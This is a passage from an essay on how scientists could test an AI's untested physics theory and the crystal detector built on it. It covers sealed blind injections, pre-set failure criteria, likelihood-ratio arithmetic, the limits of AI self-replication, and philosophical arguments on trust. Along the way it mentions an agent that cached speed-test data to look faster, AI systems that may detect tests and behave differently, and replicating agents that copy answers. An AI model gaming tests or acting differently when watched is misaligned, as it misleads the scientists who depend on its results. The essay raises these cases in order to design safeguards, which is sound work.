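The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had a team that was sharing its research with Claude, and that the new finding matched the team's work. He wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations, which the company denies. If it did, there may have been only one discovery, reported twice, rather than two made separately. This matters little for whether ART exists, because anyone can look at the DNA. It could matter a great deal when an instrument rests on an AI's own untested theory, because a leak could make one result look like an independent confirmation of another.

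### A procedure for the hard case

People could test the crystal detector in five steps, most of them adapted from checks that scientists already use.

1. *Separate what the instrument needs from what is under test.* The detector needs heat to warm the crystal, a thermometer that responds, and a program that recognises pulses, all of which accepted physics can cover. Only the AI's theory supplies the particle and the energy it leaves. Writing this down exposes circular reasoning. If the program keeps only pulses with the size that the theory predicts, for example, their size can't count as evidence for the theory.

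2. *Find a range where an accepted instrument also works.* X-rays of known energy will heat the crystal, and ordinary detectors can measure the same X-rays. The testers can start with strong pulses and work down to the weakest that an accepted detector can still register. This checks the crystal, the thermometer and the program without assuming that the particle exists, though it doesn't cover weaker pulses.

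3. *Have people inject and withhold signals under sealed keys.* A small heater on the crystal can imitate a particle's pulse. A random draw decides which trials get one, and the key, a list of those trials, stays sealed until the AI's answers are on record. LIGO's blind injections kept the analysts from knowing what to expect. Here the key must also be out of reach of the software, on paper or on a computer with no connection to the AI. One of GWAgent's agents had already made its program look faster by storing data from the speed test.

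4. *Let supporters of a rival theory set some of the tests.* Physicists who suspect the clamps could loosen them and predict that the pulses will become rarer. The AI's theory predicts no change. A theory's author tends to think of tests that the theory would pass, and an AI may be no better at this. When Charles Young questioned Claude about its collider design, it seldom raised a problem he hadn't asked about.

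5. *Fix in advance what would count as failure, separately for the instrument and the theory.* The testers might agree that the instrument fails if it finds fewer than 80 of 100 heater pulses or gives more than 5 false alarms in 100 blank trials. Its readings would then count for neither side. If it passes, but a two-kilogram crystal doesn't produce about twice as many pulses, the theory fails.

The last step deals with Duhem's problem, which is that a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong. People have always been able to rescue a theory by changing some other assumption, but that used to take time and effort, and an AI can suggest a dozen such changes in a minute. King says that more autonomous systems will need, among other things, to be able to distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment. He also proposes that every claim come with a record of the hypothesis,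 the experiments, the reasons for choosing them and the analyses. Such a record would show whether anyone had changed the criteria after seeing the data.

Any pass mark will sometimes give the wrong verdict. If the limit is 5 false alarms in 100, an instrument with a true false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would still pass about 6 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 3 per cent would fail about 8 per cent of the time. The testers should work out these risks when they choose the limit.

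### Ninety detections and three false alarms

Suppose the testers run 200 trials in random order, 100 with a heater pulse and 100 without. The detector reports 90 of the pulses and gives 3 false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.03 = 30, so a report is 30 times as likely with a pulse as without one.

A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds. If someone gives a probability of 0.10 that a trial contains a pulse, the odds are 1 to 9. If the detector reports a pulse, the ratio is 30, so the odds rise to 30 to 9, a probability of 0.77. If the detector reports nothing, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.97, and the probability falls to about 0.01.

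The false-alarm rate is the weak point because it is based on three events. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for a rate of 3 in 100 is 0.62 to 8.5 per cent.

| True false-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a pulse after a report, starting from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62% | 145 | 0.94 |
| 3% | 30 | 0.77 |
| 8.5% | 10.6 | 0.54 |

The detection rate is also uncertain, between about 82 and 95 per cent, but the ratio varies only from 27 to 32 across that range. The testers would therefore learn more from extra blank trials than from extra pulses. If they ran 1,000 blank trials and counted 30 false alarms, the interval for the false-alarm rate would narrow to between 2.0 and 4.3 per cent, and the ratio would lie between about 21 and 44. Even a result of no false alarms in 100 blank trials would leave some uncertainty, because an instrument with a true false-alarm rate of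 3 per cent would produce it about once in 20 attempts.

The number of false alarms also depends on how long each trial lasts. At a rate of 3 per cent, hour-long trials produce less than one false alarm a day, while minute-long trials produce about 43, which could easily hide five real pulses.

### When a good score does not carry over

All these figures are for heater pulses. They apply to the particles the detector is meant to find only if those particles affect it in much the same way. The same condition applied to the calibration pulses in the dispute over Weber's bars. A particle might, for instance, leave its energy in a different part of the crystal or release it more slowly.

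The system might also recognise the test. The heater's switch might cause a faint electrical click, and a trained program could learn to report the click and score 90 and 3 without being able to detect a particle. A more capable system might work out from the schedule or the wording of its instructions that people were testing it, and take more care than usual. King points out that nature, unlike a business rival or an enemy, isn't trying to deceive the scientist. Many scientific checks rely on this, but testers can't assume the same of a system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

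The effect on the example can be large. Suppose the test score carries over to real particles with some probability. Suppose also that if it doesn't, the program is biased towards its author's theory and gives a positive report 95 per cent of the time, whether or not a particle is there.

| Probability that the score carries over | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a particle after a report, starting from 0.10 |
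|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 4.3 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.17 |

A 10 per cent doubt about whether the test was realistic therefore cuts the ratio from 30 to 7.4. More trials with the same heater would not help, because they would only measure more precisely how the detector responds to that heater.

Using several kinds of surrogate would help more. The testers could use flashes of light and X-rays as well as the heater, let a separate group build the equipment without telling the AI how it works, and spread the tests over months of normal running. If the detector finds every kind of pulse equally well, it probably isn't relying on a quirk of one of them, though it could still miss a particle that behaved like none of them.

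### Copies of one AI as replicators

Suppose a hundred copies of the AI repeat the analysis and all reach the same result. The copies have the same training, so if one has a false belief about how crystals crack, the others probably have it too. A hundred copies would therefore be little better than one at catching such an error. They can catch accidental slips, such as a misread file or a programming error that occurs only in some runs. The second agent in Anthropic's search also protected mainly against slips of this kind.

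Agents can also influence one another. An agent that knows the first answer can easily cheat on a replication by adjusting its analysis until it gets the same one. If a hundred agents can read each other's work, they may agree because they all copied the same shortcut.

Keeping the agents apart and not telling them the expected answer would stop a shortcut from spreading, but would not change what they learned in training. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, though they have probably learned from many of the same papers. A more independent replication would use another laboratory, an analysis written by people and, if possible, a detector that does not use crystals. King likewise wants results to be reproduced by independent laboratories and implementations rather than repeated on the same platform.

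### What a computer-checked proof adds

The AI might also write a formal proof, with every step checkable by computer, that its theory implies five pulses a day in a one-kilogram crystal. If the detector then found nothing, nobody could blame a mistake in the derivation, which is a good reason to ask for such a proof.

But the proof starts from the theory's assumptions and does not test them. Nineteenth-century astronomers correctly calculated from Newton's theory how fast the other planets should turn Mercury's orbit, but the orbit turned about 43 seconds of arc a century faster. Some astronomers kept the theory and attributed the difference to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, which a few reported seeing. General relativity later accounted for the difference. The error was in Newton's theory of gravity, so a computer could have checked every line of the astronomers' calculation without finding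 it.

People also have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, a proof about the energy entering the crystal would not cover the energy the thermometer registers.

Zitnik explains why progress in mathematics does not transfer directly to laboratory science. In mathematics and program search, an AI can generate many candidates and check each with little effort. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. The crystal detector presents a similar problem, since a proof might take the AI an afternoon but the crystal would have to run for months.

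### Testing an AI on science whose outcome is known

Nobody knows yet whether a new theory is right, but many old disputes have been settled. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported the proposal in *'It's Soon'* in October 2026. Hassabis suggested it as a test for general intelligence, but it could also serve as a known-target test of how well an AI proposes theories.

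Keeping later knowledge out would be difficult. Old texts often survive in annotated modern editions, and the people who select them know which ones turned out to matter. Even the question implies that Newton's theory needs replacing. Testers could run a null test by asking about things that nobody could have known in 1911, such as the results of later experiments. If the AI did better than chance on these questions, its success with relativity would mean little.

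General relativity was also a bold idea that turned out to be right, so an AI that favoured every bold idea might pass. A fair test needs ideas that turned out to be wrong too. Testers could give the AI what scientists had published about N-rays by the summer of 1904, or about mesosomes by 1969, and ask it whether they were real. The testers could then count detections and false alarms as they did for the crystal.

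Few historical cases are suitable for testing an AI's judgement of new ideas. Suppose an AI accepts 18 of 20 ideas that proved right and 2 of 20 that proved wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. With so few cases, the true rate at which it accepts wrong ideas could be from about 1 to 32 per cent. The ratio could therefore be as low as 2.8 or as high as 73.

Simulated worlds could provide many more cases. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, suggest trying out different rules for doing science in such worlds and scoring the resulting discoveries. The laws of an invented world appear in no textbook, so an AI can't have learned them in training. Krenn and Champion warn that a set of rules might come to score higher without producing better science. A simulated world is also likely to be simpler than the real one, so success there might not carry over.

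### Whether a good record is enough

One answer to the hard case is that people can trust an AI without knowing how it works if it has been right often enough. Many people rely on thermometers for this reason. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a general version of this idea in 1979. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) considers how it applies to deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers.

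An AI can easily build a track record when people can check each of its results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside laboratories tested proteins Claude had designed to attach to particular targets. The laboratories didn't have to accept any new theory of Claude's to find out whether a protein attached. After a few hundred such tests, people would have a good idea of how likely the next design was to work.

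The crystal detector has no such record with the particle, because nobody else can detect it. Its AI might still have a good record with other theories, which would be a reason to start from a higher probability. Someone who started at 0.50 instead of 0.10 would reach 0.97 after one report with a likelihood ratio of 30. But the record has to include failures. Anthropic's agents filed 19 reports, including the one on ART, and biologists would need to know how all 19 turned out to judge how reliable the agents are. Even a good record in biology would be weak evidence about a theory of particles.

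Duede doubts that even a specific network's record is enough to justify trusting it. Developers normally test a network on data from the same source as its training examples. Networks that score equally well on such a test can behave very differently in use, and nobody yet knows how to predict which will fail. Rare events also happen more often in many real settings than people expect. In the crystal example, a disturbance that affects one trial in 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of turning up in 100 blank trials, but it would occur about nine times in a year of hourly trials.

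This is a good objection to relying only on a score, but 3 false alarms in 100 is still much better evidence than no test at all. One remedy is to keep running blank trials for as long as the detector is in use.

### Duede on instruments and experts

Duede also argues that the other familiar reasons for trusting an instrument don't apply to deep learning. Some instruments are reliable because a physical process connects them to the target. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others, and the device registers the resulting charge. Once people have found the conditions under which such a process works consistently, they can trust it without understanding it, as Galileo's contemporaries did with the telescope. Other instruments, such as simulations, are reliable because people know the mathematical principles behind each step.

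A trained network is a mathematical function, so, according to Duede, no physical process guarantees its answers. Nobody chose its principles, either. Training set its numbers, and researchers can't yet translate them into general rules they could check.

Trust in deep learning isn't like trust in experts either. A physicist who can't follow a mathematician's proof may accept the theorem on the mathematician's reputation, but only because somebody else can examine the proof. Duede argues that nobody can examine a network's reasons for its answers, even if it has them. Duede concludes that scientists' trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification, which philosophers have yet to work out, but not that the trust is mistaken.

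In the hard case, the objection applies fully only if the analysis includes a trained network. The crystal and thermometer are ordinary physical devices, which people can trust on the same grounds as a Geiger counter. If the AI wrote its analysis as ordinary code, people can read it and check each step, as they would with a simulation.

The theory is also written down, with any derivations and evidence the AI has supplied. In Duede's account, evidence and reasoning, rather than the expert's character, justify an expert's claim. People can judge the AI's theory by its evidence and reasoning too, even if they can't find out what happened inside the network that produced it. They would be in the position Duede describes if they accepted the theory because the AI was usually right, or if the derivation was too long for anybody to follow.

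### Krenn and Champion on understanding

Krenn and Champion worry less about opaque networks than about results that nobody understands. They say people can verify a machine's designs with tools that do not depend on the machine, but they expect to confirm more and more results without understanding why they work. After half a year of analyzing Urania's designs, for example, Krenn's team could calculate how they would perform but had not found the general idea behind them.

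Checking with independent tools works for Urania because everybody accepts the physics in the simulator. It does not work for the disputed part of the hard case. A simulator with only accepted physics will show no pulses from new particles, and one that includes the AI's theory will show five a day. Each result follows from the assumptions built into the simulator, so only an experiment can help decide between them.

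Krenn and Champion borrow their idea of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand something if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. In the hard case, a physicist with this ability might see at once how the number of pulses should change in a different material or deep underground, and could suggest a test that the AI had not thought of. Critics need the same ability to find a theory's weak points, because if only the AI can work out what its theory predicts, they have to ask the AI where it might be wrong.

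Krenn and Champion want researchers to build a "Teacher AI" that explains machine discoveries, answers questions and sets exercises. This could help people understand a theory, but it would not show that the theory is true. Joseph Priestley understood phlogiston theory well and could use it to interpret his experiments, even though the theory was wrong. An AI that teaches its own theory is also not an independent source, and a clear explanation may make people less likely to look for faults in it.

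The exercises could be more useful if some had no known answer. After the lessons, physicists could predict, without the AI's help, what the crystal would do in an untried arrangement, and seal their predictions. Physicists who favoured the clamp explanation could do the same. A third group could then run the experiment.
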